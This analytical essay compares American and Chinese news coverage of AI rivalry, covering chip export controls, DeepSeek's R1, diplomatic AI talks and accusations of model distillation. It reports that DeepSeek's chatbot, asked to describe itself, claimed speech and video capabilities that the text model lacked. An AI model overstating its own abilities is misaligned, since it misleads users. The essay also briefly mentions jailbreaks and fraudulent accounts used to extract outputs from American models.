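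The theme of self-reliance was stronger in other articles. An unnamed executive told Ma that tighter restrictions would make Chinese companies "double down" on finding breakthroughs. On 10 October, an opinion piece from CGTN (2022), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, predicted a "new dawn of innovation and self-reliance". As evidence, it said that shares in Chinese chipmakers had started surging in September, when news of the restrictions began to come out. *U.S. aims to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips* (Gordon, 2022), published in Fortune the same day, reported that shares in Chinese chipmakers had fallen because investors feared the controls would severely hurt them. Both statements could be true, since they concern different weeks, but each writer chose the price movement that suited the story.

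Commercial media were less defiant. Caixin's *How China Should Respond to 'Decoupling'* (2022), an editorial of 17 October, also said that Washington was trying to thwart China's chip industry, but it treated the controls as part of a wider split in the world economy and praised European leaders who resisted that split. According to a summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy (CCAS), the magazine concluded that China should signal more strongly that it would keep opening up. The summary also describes a Caixin report in which experts expected the controls to limit Chinese chipmakers in the short term and named "advanced military weapons" among the products that depend on such chips, a connection *China Daily* had left out.

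Some Chinese readers were sceptical too. *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, includes a post arguing that China's huge market would eventually defeat the American restrictions. One of the most popular replies was "can our market produce technology?"

American and party-state outlets broadly agreed that the United States meant to hold back China's chip industry, and both described this as the stronger side acting on the weaker. Reuters and the Chinese foreign ministry even used the same English verb, "hobble". The outlets disagreed about the cause, and therefore about who was to blame. American reporters attributed the controls to China's weapons and surveillance, while party-state writers attributed them to American selfishness. The coverage was a mirror image in Bronfenbrenner's sense only in that each side blamed the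 other, because their accusations differed. In 2022 China accused America of dominating the world economy, while America accused China of arming itself and watching its citizens.

Each press was also responding to the other country. People's Daily Online's *US chip ban on China a dangerous game for all*, published on 22 November 2022, accused Washington of suppressing "its imagined enemy" and cited in support the American historian Chris Miller, whose book *Chip War* had just appeared. In Washington, CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief that the United States wanted to contain China, and would probably make China invest more in its own chips. This resembles the loop that The Nation described in 1960, although here government action did more to drive it than newspapers did.

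### Warnings in American papers, progress in Chinese ones

The chip dispute was only a small part of what either press published about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the wider coverage in *The Many Morals of AI*, using 12,924 English-language articles from 12 newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI and the other 4,000 were for comparison.

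Piper and Pearman studied the lesson a reader would take from each article, which they call its story moral. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state each moral in one sentence and then reduce it to at most three keywords. An AI article counted as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "accountability". A second list, with words such as "progress" and "opportunity", identified morals of innovation. The models also classified each article as positive, neutral or negative. When people checked the keywords for 100 articles, they rated 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

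North American newspapers were the most cautionary. The share of their AI articles with a cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points higher than in the other three regions combined. They also put less weight than the others on words such as "development", "collaboration" and "cooperation". But North American articles were more often negative whatever the subject. An estimated 33% of their AI articles and 41% of their comparison articles were negative, while no other region exceeded 15% and 25%, respectively. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that American caution about AI is largely part of a general habit of negative reporting.

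The combined figure hides a difference between regions. Converting their results into odds, with North America set at 1, gives the following picture.

| Region | Odds of a cautionary moral | Odds after allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Middle East | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Sentiment accounts for nearly all of the gap between North America and the Middle East. It accounts for less of the gap with China, which was the widest both before and after adjusting for sentiment.

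The adjustment for sentiment may also remove some of the caution that the study set out to measure. In their printed prompts, Piper and Pearman asked the models how each article represented AI, not how gloomy it was overall, and an article that puts AI in a bad light will usually contain a warning about it. The true difference in attitudes to AI could therefore be larger than 5 points. The evidence for a general habit of negativity is also weaker than it looks, because the models were asked about AI even in articles that had little to do with it.

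The American papers warned their readers about AI more often, while the papers from China more often told them about progress, much as Nguyen and Hekman had found with the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*. This is evidence against the idea that American and Chinese papers simply mirror each other, since warnings would then be about equally common in both.

The study cannot settle the question, however, because it measures how each press wrote about AI in general, without singling out articles about the rival country. Its North American group includes Canada's *Globe and Mail*. Its Chinese group consists of the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and *China Daily*, which is aimed at foreigners, so the study does not cover *People's Daily* or Chinese television. It also does not measure race frames or catastrophic risk. Its list of cautionary words includes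 "security", so it could count an article warning that Chinese AI endangers America together with one warning that nobody will be able to control AI. The last articles date from September 2024, so the study does not cover reporting on DeepSeek's success four months later.

An earlier study of Chinese coverage, van Noort's *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (2022), analysed 50 videos about AI from CGTN's YouTube channel. They were the first 50 results of a search in March 2021, and the oldest dated from 2016. Most were upbeat. They showed AI in hospitals, airports and sewage works, and one boasted that 32% of Chinese businesses used AI, compared with 22% of American ones. The videos also framed AI as a race, with presenters asking whether China could overtake the United States and describing China as "eager to join the race".

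These videos mostly portrayed the United States as a frightened competitor. One host asked a guest whether America was "suddenly losing confidence in itself", and another speaker insisted that Chinese companies did not copy or steal. A viewer would have concluded that America's fear was the problem and that China was nobody's enemy. By October 2022 Chinese state outlets were describing the United States as a hegemon that wanted to destroy a Chinese industry, a much darker portrayal. Some of the contrast may come from comparing technology features with editorials about sanctions.

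Van Noort found that CGTN's videos also discussed the dangers of AI, including lost jobs, data privacy, faked videos and military uses. A presenter quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The videos tended to answer these worries quickly, for example by pointing out that face recognition finds missing people and catches criminals. Van Noort studied how CGTN used emotions and did not count how often each appeared, so the study shows that state media raised the risks of AI but not how prominently.

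Reporters inside China could be more critical. *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, an academic study of 23 investigations of AI and algorithms in Chinese news media from 2019 to 2023, found that journalists criticised several aspects of these systems and called for urgent state regulation. Most of the criticism was of private platforms. Chinese journalists could therefore write about harm from AI without involving the United States, presenting the Chinese government as the protector.

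### Four occasions when shared danger was the news

In late 2023 the two governments began to talk publicly about the dangers AI posed to both countries. Individual reports and official statements show how the press in each country led its coverage of these talks, but not how typical those reports were.

On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text calls for keeping AI under human control and out of the hands of terrorists. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, so the shared-risk and containment frames appear in the same document. Theseira notes in *China's Strategic Narratives About AI on YouTube* that Xi stressed a greater say for developing countries, and that China uses state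 media such as CGTN to spread its ideas about AI to foreign audiences.

Party-state media led with diplomacy and presented the initiative as China's contribution to the world. American reporters at the forum were more interested in Vladimir Putin, its most prominent guest. The larger AI story in Washington was rivalry, because the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls the day before to stop Nvidia from selling chips to China that were designed to fall just below the 2022 limits.

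Two weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. The United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The *New York Times* ran the headline "Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm". Western reports also covered some British politicians' objections to inviting China.

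Chinese news reports drew on the science ministry's account, which focused on diplomacy and described Wu's delegation explaining Xi's initiative and meeting with other countries. Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", a principle that conflicted with American chip controls. China had backed the joint warning but was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to test new models with the leading companies.

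Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in California that November to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over restrictions on technology. Afterwards both sides called the meeting constructive. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions and pressure.

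Each government had described the other as part of the danger, the Americans because of how China used AI and the Chinese because of how the US restricted it. The Associated Press put both complaints in its headline, so its readers learned of the first official talks on AI risk mainly as a quarrel. Xinhua's account opened with the dialogue and the wish to cooperate, then reported China's protest. The talks also competed for attention with other news from Washington, since Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and higher duties on Chinese chips the same day.

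The most specific agreement came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, two months before Donald Trump returned to office. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters headlined one report "Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms", one of the clearest examples of the cooperation frame that American readers saw in these years. Much other American coverage led with Xi's message that he was ready to work with Trump, and so focused on the future of the rivalry.

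The Chinese government's account of the meeting also included the nuclear commitment, but well down a long text. Before that, it gave Xi's lessons from four years of relations with Biden, including that containing China was unwise and bound to fail, and four "red lines" that Washington must not cross, beginning with Taiwan. Party-state media followed that order, leading with the state of the relationship and Xi's conditions for improving it. Neither government said how it would verify that the other was keeping the commitment.

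## January 2025: two accounts of DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a "reasoning" AI model that works through a problem in steps and can change its approach before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was selling at a much higher price. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's trained parameters and run the model themselves, which makes it an open-weight model, though most reporters called it "open-source".

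The stock market reacted to the news a week later. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and investors had begun to question whether AI companies needed so many expensive chips. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, fell 17% that day. The company lost $589 billion in value, a stock market record according to Fortune (2025).

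### What the $5.6 million covered

Reporters in both countries repeated a training cost of about $5.6 million. The figure came from a December 2024 paper by DeepSeek's researchers about V3, the model from which they built R1. They multiplied the roughly 2.8 million hours their chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. They stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the price of buying chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The Korea Times (2025) correctly reported the figure as the cost of training V3.

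Other reports left out these limits. An AFP story published by Fortune (2025) gave $5.6 million as the cost of "developing" the model and compared it with the billions that American companies had put into AI. The Washington Times (2025) compared one analyst's estimate of $6 million with a projection of $1 trillion for the entire American industry, which would make almost any single model look cheap. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, wrote the same week that training one of Anthropic's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei was a competitor, but if his figure is right, DeepSeek's saving was real, though far smaller than the headlines implied.

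### American coverage: from Sputnik to the bans

On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". By Monday evening the Associated Press, AFP and the *Washington Times* had reported the comment. The comparison was familiar from the years after 2017, when one American writer used it to call for more government spending on science. Andreessen, by contrast, had warned that too much regulation would let China get ahead, according to *What is DeepSeek?* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press explainer. The explainer also noted that he had advised Trump on technology policy.

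Sputnik was also a poor comparison, because the Soviet Union built its satellite in a secret state programme, while DeepSeek was a private company that published its methods along with its model. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told O'Brien that DeepSeek was using techniques "everybody's experimenting with". Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI*, an article by a media researcher at an Australian university, argues that such metaphors help lay readers but can raise hopes and fears beyond the evidence, and that the first framing of an uncertain event can affect later policy. Its example is the cloning of Dolly the sheep. After scientists announced it in 1997, many governments banned human cloning, although there was no evidence that anyone could do it.

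Much of Monday's coverage was about money. *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (Aspan, 2025), a report for the public radio network NPR, opened with the prospect that China would "burst Silicon Valley's AI bubble", which attributed the trouble to overpriced American companies. AllSides compared three outlets and found that Fox Business concentrated on share prices, Wired on DeepSeek's history, and MarketWatch on the public excitement and on cyberattacks against the company. Market reports also used the language of a contest. AFP quoted an analyst who wondered whether China "could win the AI race".

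Reporters also doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips and gave a confusing range of numbers. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* in *Fortune*, reported DeepSeek's claim that it had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, obtained before the export controls, and about 2,000 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Week (2025) instead reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had stockpiled "thousands" of the better H100s before Washington blocked them. Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had secretly acquired 50,000 H100s. Kahn offered no support for that number beyond Wang's word, and Scale AI sold its services to DeepSeek's American rivals. Kahn also wrongly said, in DeepSeek's favour, that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, when only the much smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1 could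 do that.

Politicians also responded on Monday. Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" and cheaper models a very positive development. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* quotes him as saying that American industries had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". His AI adviser, David Sacks, used the news to defend Trump's decision, made on the day of R1's release, to cancel a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In a post that BlockTempo (2025) reproduces, Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

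Sacks was using the race story to argue against a safety rule, and his factual premise was shaky. The Monash article points out that since 2023 China had required companies to complete a security review and get approval before offering an AI product to the public. The Chinese rules deal largely with political content, so they are not equivalent to Biden's order. Still, Chinese companies faced a check before release that American companies did not.

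Deutsche Welle (2025), the German broadcaster, reported in Chinese that Sacks said on Tuesday there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop its own, a practice called distillation. OpenAI responded less directly, saying that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to copy leading American developers, but not naming DeepSeek. The dispute over distillation grew much larger over the next year and a half.

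Data security and censorship gave the threat frame a stronger basis. Reuters noted that DeepSeek stored its users' information on servers in China. When the BBC asked the chatbot what had happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, it gave no details of the massacre. CNBC reported that the US Navy had emailed staff on the Friday before the crash, telling them not to use DeepSeek because of security and ethical concerns. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the other governments that blocked the app or banned it from official devices.

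### Had the chip controls failed?

American newspapers and magazines carried both answers to this question. The week before the crash, the law professor Angela Zhang argued in the *Financial Times*, a British paper with many American readers, that the controls had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to economise. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus made a similar case. But Miles Brundage, a policy expert who had recently left OpenAI, said that a company that could do a lot with few chips would do even better with many. Kahn agreed with Brundage and added that cheaper AI could raise demand for chips, because people have often used more of a resource in total when they could use it more efficiently.

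V3 was weak evidence for either account. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, so the model's success was a poor test of the stricter rules. V3 did show that the original rules had left Chinese companies enough computing power to get close to the American leaders. It is harder to establish whether scarcity caused DeepSeek's ingenuity, because American engineers also had reasons to cut costs.

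### Chinese coverage: pride in foreign praise

DeepSeek's success came as China closed for the Lunar New Year, and officials said little at first. Party-state outlets relied heavily on praise from abroad. On 29 January the state agency China News Service published *人气超ChatGPT的“东方力量”,DeepSeek强在哪?* ("An 'Eastern power' more popular than ChatGPT: what are DeepSeek's strengths?"; 魏, 2025). As evidence of DeepSeek's strength, it cited the *New York Times*, Reuters and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called R1 impressive. To describe the technology, 魏 asked DeepSeek's chatbot and printed its answer. The answer listed speech recognition and video analysis as capabilities, though R1, a text model, could do neither, and it included security and privacy protection among the chatbot's strengths. That week, American reporters were questioning how the chatbot handled data.

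In an English-language report, the state news agency Xinhua used remarks by Andreessen, the investor whose Sputnik post alarmed Americans, as a tribute to R1. It quoted his description of R1 as one of the most amazing breakthroughs he had ever seen, along with his comments on its low cost.

Chinese social media posts were less restrained. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* collected posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Feng Ji, whose company made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, thought DeepSeek might "change a nation's fortune". Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of *Global Times*, wrote that it "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". Another user said the chip ban had "failed completely" and had hurt America more than China. The most popular joke of the week was an answer from DeepSeek's own chatbot that listed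 six reasons for Nvidia's fall and described it as having "nothing to do with DeepSeek". Bloomberg also reported that China's leading chip companies were believed to be several generations behind Taiwan's.

One official commentary did appear during the holiday. The publicity department of the Communist Party in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, posted it on 28 January, and Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025) translates it in full. It repeats the containment frame, calling American restrictions "relentless" and arguing that they cannot halt China's progress. Its cost comparison is fairer than those in many newspapers because it compares the training of one model with the training of another. However, it estimates DeepSeek's cost at less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4o, although OpenAI had not published what it spent. Like other reports, it also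 attributes V3's cost to R1.

Half of the commentary's advice is directed at its own side. It criticises both people who celebrate each breakthrough as if China were "light-years ahead" and people who despair that China is decades behind, and it asks readers to acknowledge strengths without exaggerating them. *People's Daily*'s website had similarly criticised boastful journalists in 2018. The commentary cautions against pride but does not mention the dangers of AI. Because it came from a provincial department, it is weak evidence of what the central leadership wanted.

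National outlets were back at work by early February, when Global Times published *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), titled after the American slogan for tightly restricting a few vital technologies. The editorial argued that attempts to "monopolize technology" under the pretext of national security were doomed, and it treated possible intellectual property claims against DeepSeek as another way to block it. It cited the American economist Tyler Cowen on the unintended effects of the chip ban. The Chinese press could take the argument that controls backfire from the American press without reporting the replies to it.

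The same editorial ended with one sentence proposing that China and the United States work together on ethical standards for AI, cross-border data transfers and defence against cyberattacks. The cooperation frame therefore appeared in a hostile text, though in an English-language paper with many foreign readers. *Global Times* did not mention that people might lose control of AI.

Openness was the other theme of the Chinese coverage. Yu (2025), in *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, an English-language opinion piece in *Science and Technology Daily*, presented DeepSeek's free release as "a vision of openness and collaboration" and quoted a founder of Hugging Face, the American website where developers share models. The Zhejiang commentary contrasted open Chinese models with foreign ones that were closing to protect profits, and quoted an American scientist at Nvidia who thought DeepSeek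 was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive. Yann LeCun of Meta, which also released open models, made a similar point in the American press, describing the episode as open models surpassing proprietary ones rather than China surpassing the United States. Chinese outlets used the contrast between open and closed models to accuse America of monopoly.

Some of this confidence faded within weeks. On 24 February, the Shanghai news magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) printed an expert's claim that DeepSeek had broken America's ambition to monopolise AI. It then reported that Nvidia's shares had climbed back because even DeepSeek's clever methods needed computing power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was planning to spend $75 billion that year, 42% more than the year before. The magazine concluded that an efficiency breakthrough was making companies compete even more fiercely for computing power.

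### Two explainers of the same crash

Two articles about the events of 27 January are similar enough to compare directly. One is O'Brien's Associated Press explainer, written that day. The other is CCTV's *所有人都在讨论的“DeepSeek”,究竟是啥?* ("What exactly is the 'DeepSeek' that everyone is discussing?", 2025), which the website of *Global Times*' Chinese edition posted on 28 January. Both open with the fall in American shares and then explain what DeepSeek is. The table shows Entman's four elements for each.

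| Element | Associated Press (O'Brien) | CCTV |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A Chinese company may have caught up cheaply, which casts doubt on American spending plans and chip controls | American technology companies no longer look invincible to investors; DeepSeek is under cyberattack |
| Cause | Low prices, with hype adding to the panic; one expert also sees political timing by China | DeepSeek's technical breakthrough and low costs |
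| Judgement | Fine work, but no miracle, and the market overreacted | An important contribution to the AI revolution |
| Remedy | Less regulation, according to Andreessen; closing loopholes in the controls, according to Trump | None, beyond DeepSeek's temporary limits on new accounts |
| Danger common to both countries | None | None |

Both articles present nearly the same problem, an American lead that suddenly looks less secure. CCTV even took its explanation from Wall Street. Its main analyst was Brian Jacobsen of the American firm Annex Wealth Management, whom Reuters also quoted on the crash, and its warmest praise for DeepSeek came from a vice-chairman of the Nasdaq exchange. The articles differ on the remedy. The American one described two things the US government might do, while CCTV presented a success that needed no response.

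The CCTV article does not use the containment frame. It covers Nvidia's loss but does not mention the American controls on the company's chips, which *Global Times* would soon make the main point of the story. O'Brien's article for the Associated Press discusses the controls at length. Neither article mentions American complaints about censorship.

Both accounts mention that R1 was released on 20 January, but they link the date to different events. O'Brien noted that it was the day of Trump's inauguration and quoted Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, who called the timing "political in nature" and thought China wanted to make the controls look futile. CCTV noted that the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos opened that day, which suggests a Chinese success before a global audience. Neither article includes evidence that DeepSeek chose the date because of these events.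 The company may have wanted to finish before the holiday.

O'Brien was more careful than CCTV about the cost. The article gave no dollar figure and quoted Rasgon admitting that he had no idea what DeepSeek's economics looked like. CCTV stated as fact that R1 had cost $5.6 million to train and compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies had invested.

These are only two articles, chosen because they match in date and purpose, and both are milder than much of the coverage at the time. They are still a useful check on the mirror image. The same event gave American readers a reason to worry and Chinese readers a reason for pride, and apart from Allen's remark on the timing, neither article describes the other country as wicked.

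### The tone of 27 articles

A study in *SAGE Open* compared 14 Chinese and 13 Western news articles about DeepSeek, all in English. The software ATLAS.ti used its built-in word list to classify the articles' sentences as positive, neutral or negative, which produced 1,039 classified passages.

| Tone | Chinese outlets (490 passages) | Western outlets (549 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64.7% | 65.6% |
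| Positive | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Negative | 16.9% | 26.6% |

About two thirds of the passages on each side were neutral. Among the rest, as expected, Western passages were more than three times as likely to be negative as positive, while Chinese passages were almost evenly split. A statistical test found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, though it was small (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the test treats every passage as independent evidence, and the passages came from only 27 articles. A single reporter could supply dozens of negative passages, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

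The software also measured a sentence's overall tone, not its attitude toward DeepSeek. A sentence about a trillion dollars vanishing from American stocks is negative even if the writer admires R1. The study's examples of negative coverage include a Chinese statement that DeepSeek had "upended beliefs" that American controls were holding China back, and a Western report of the argument that the controls had backfired. The two passages make almost the same claim, though in the Chinese article it is closer to a boast. The study notes that the negativity in Chinese coverage was often directed at American policy.

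The study's "Western" sample was not only American, since it included the BBC. The Chinese articles were also in English, so they show what outlets such as Xinhua told foreign readers. The study didn't compare these articles with coverage of other subjects, so part of the gap could come from the general negativity that Piper and Pearman found in North American newspapers. The large neutral share is the finding least affected by these problems, and it agrees with what Xie and Jiang found for earlier reports in two American newspapers.

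### A reporter's objection

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for *Rest of World*, criticised the coverage in a March 2025 interview with Columbia Journalism Review. Zhou said mainstream media commonly stereotype every Chinese business, and even every individual, as acting to compete with America. To Zhou, the DeepSeek researchers who posted on X after the release seemed proud of a scientific result and eager to discuss technical problems with colleagues at American companies. One of Zhou's sources said young people in China were inspired by OpenAI, not by a wish to unseat America.

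Zhou's view on chips lay between those of the two camps in Washington. DeepSeek had challenged the idea that better models always need more chips, but it had started with a stockpile of Nvidia chips and built on Silicon Valley research that had used a great many chips. Zhou thought researchers in the two countries cooperated more than people assumed, particularly on open-source work.

This is one reporter's judgement. Researchers who post in English on X, which China blocks, are probably among the company's most outward-looking people, and their motives may differ from the Chinese government's. The Columbia Journalism Review's introduction to the interview claims more broadly that much of the coverage of DeepSeek used a "geopolitical lens", but it gives no count, and many of the first reports were about share prices.

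Zhou's account of why Chinese voices were scarce is more persuasive because it comes from daily experience. Foreign outlets struggle to get visas for reporters in China, and Chinese citizens are usually not allowed to work there as foreign correspondents, so Zhou and most others report from a distance. Chinese executives avoid English-language media because they fear their words will become part of a US-China story. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, spoke so rarely in public that impostors could impersonate him. CCTV reported a post on X in Liang's name announcing the next release, and the following week DeepSeek warned users that accounts posting in its executives' names were fake. American reporters on deadline could not easily reach the people who had built R1, so they had to rely on investors, analysts and officials in the United States, many of whom were already talking about a race.

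## Mid-2025 to August 2026: export controls and accusations of copying

### Two plans in one week

On 23 July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, the White House published a national strategy called "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Asia Times quoted its opening, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, Shanghai's annual trade fair and diplomatic gathering. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for countries to cooperate in developing and regulating AI.

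American reporters described AI as a race with China, as the White House did, even when they quoted critics of its AI plan. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025), a news report, quoted a supporter who called the plan "a critical component" of efforts to outpace China and a critic who dismissed it as a "Silicon Valley wishlist". The headline ended "in the race against China", so readers saw both opinions as views on who would win.

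Western outlets mostly covered the Chinese plan the same way. *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (Cheng, 2025), from the business channel CNBC, listed China's call for cooperation as its first key point, but its headline continued "as global tech race heats up". GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, relayed the story with a consultant's remark that "two camps are now being formed". Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* described China as "positioning itself as an alternative to the U.S." Deutsche Welle's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) led with regulation and security risks but also mentioned a "raging tech race".

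CNBC's phrase "days after the U.S." suggests that China was responding to the United States, which is probably true of part of Li's speech. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Reuters interpreted this as a reference to American restrictions, though he did not name the United States. But the conference takes place every year, and officials are unlikely to have designed an international organisation in three days. The proposal also continued the governance initiative that Xi had announced in 2023.

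Party-state outlets presented China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organization as generosity. In Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), unnamed sources called it a way to "practice multilateralism" and a response to the Global South (developing countries). China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) stressed "open, inclusive and equitable" development. According to TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization* (2025), the commercial magazine Caixin also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had called for international cooperation on AI safety at the opening.

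Some Chinese commentary on the American plan was measured in tone. In the opinion article *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that Trump, like Biden, wanted to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition. This is close to how the White House described its own aims.

American journalists therefore repeated much of their government's language about racing, and Chinese journalists much of their government's language about cooperation. The policies differed less than the language did. *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison published by the American law and policy site Just Security, found the two strategies "converging", with both governments trying, for example, to speed up the use of AI at home. *Reading between the lines*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, examined whether the plans were similar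 but still called them "dueling".

### Nvidia's chips: blocked, sold and refused

Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within the export limits Washington set in October 2023. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

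China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" through which someone could track it or shut it down. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *People's Daily* published a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", and a social media account run by CCTV said that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

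These commentaries reversed the containment frame. In 2022 party-state writers complained that America would not sell chips to China, but in 2025 they warned Chinese companies against buying the chips it was willing to sell. They still argued that nobody could rely on Washington and that China should make its own chips.

The same thing happened with the H200, a much stronger chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China. In January the Commerce Department issued rules requiring the chips to pass through the United States for testing and part of the revenue to go to the American government. In late April Lutnick indicated that Nvidia had shipped none, according to Telegraph India's wire-style news report *White House accuses China of large-scale theft of US AI intellectual property*.

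During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. On his way home, Trump told reporters that the chips "didn't come up" in his talks with Xi, then said that they had. He said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and because it wanted to develop its own chips.

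The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, collects these reports and argues that Trump's account confused effect with cause. It says the American conditions, especially the detour for testing, gave China good reason to fear tampering. But the analysis also supports Trump's explanation, saying that China is unlikely to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies it distrusts, and that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments within China in 2025. Both governments had reasons to limit the trade, and commentators in each country focused on the other government's reasons.

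American officials also disagreed with one another. After the visit, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told NBC that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to leap ahead. In China, Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek Moments' Ahead* (2026), an English-language opinion piece, suggested that the controls "may have accelerated" Chinese progress and quoted Schmidt's admission that they had "failed to stop China". As with DeepSeek, the best evidence for the party-state argument came from an American. Chinese chipmakers did grow quickly under the controls, but Beijing had been funding their growth since long before 2022, so the controls' effect is hard to measure.

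The summit also led to a rare story about cooperation, because the two leaders agreed to restart the official AI talks that had lapsed after 2024. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", chiefly about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He said America could hold the talks because "we are in the lead", whereas the Chinese foreign ministry said the two major AI powers needed to work together on AI's development and governance.

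### "Industrial-scale" copying

Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies mostly use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that train on the answers of closed American models, whose makers forbid this and do not offer their services in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. The same month OpenAI told the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a published memorandum that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used proxy accounts to hide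 and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to extract information.

The memorandum named no company. The Next Web pointed out that it was a policy statement and came with no sanctions. But the day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

American news reports differed a good deal in how they put the charge.

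| Outlet | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | "Foreign entities primarily based in China" | Copied models through surrogate accounts |
| Associated Press | Foreign tech companies, with China singled out | "Exploitation" of American models |
| Semafor | China | "AI theft" |
| Washington Examiner | China | "Espionage", by "cracking into" American networks |

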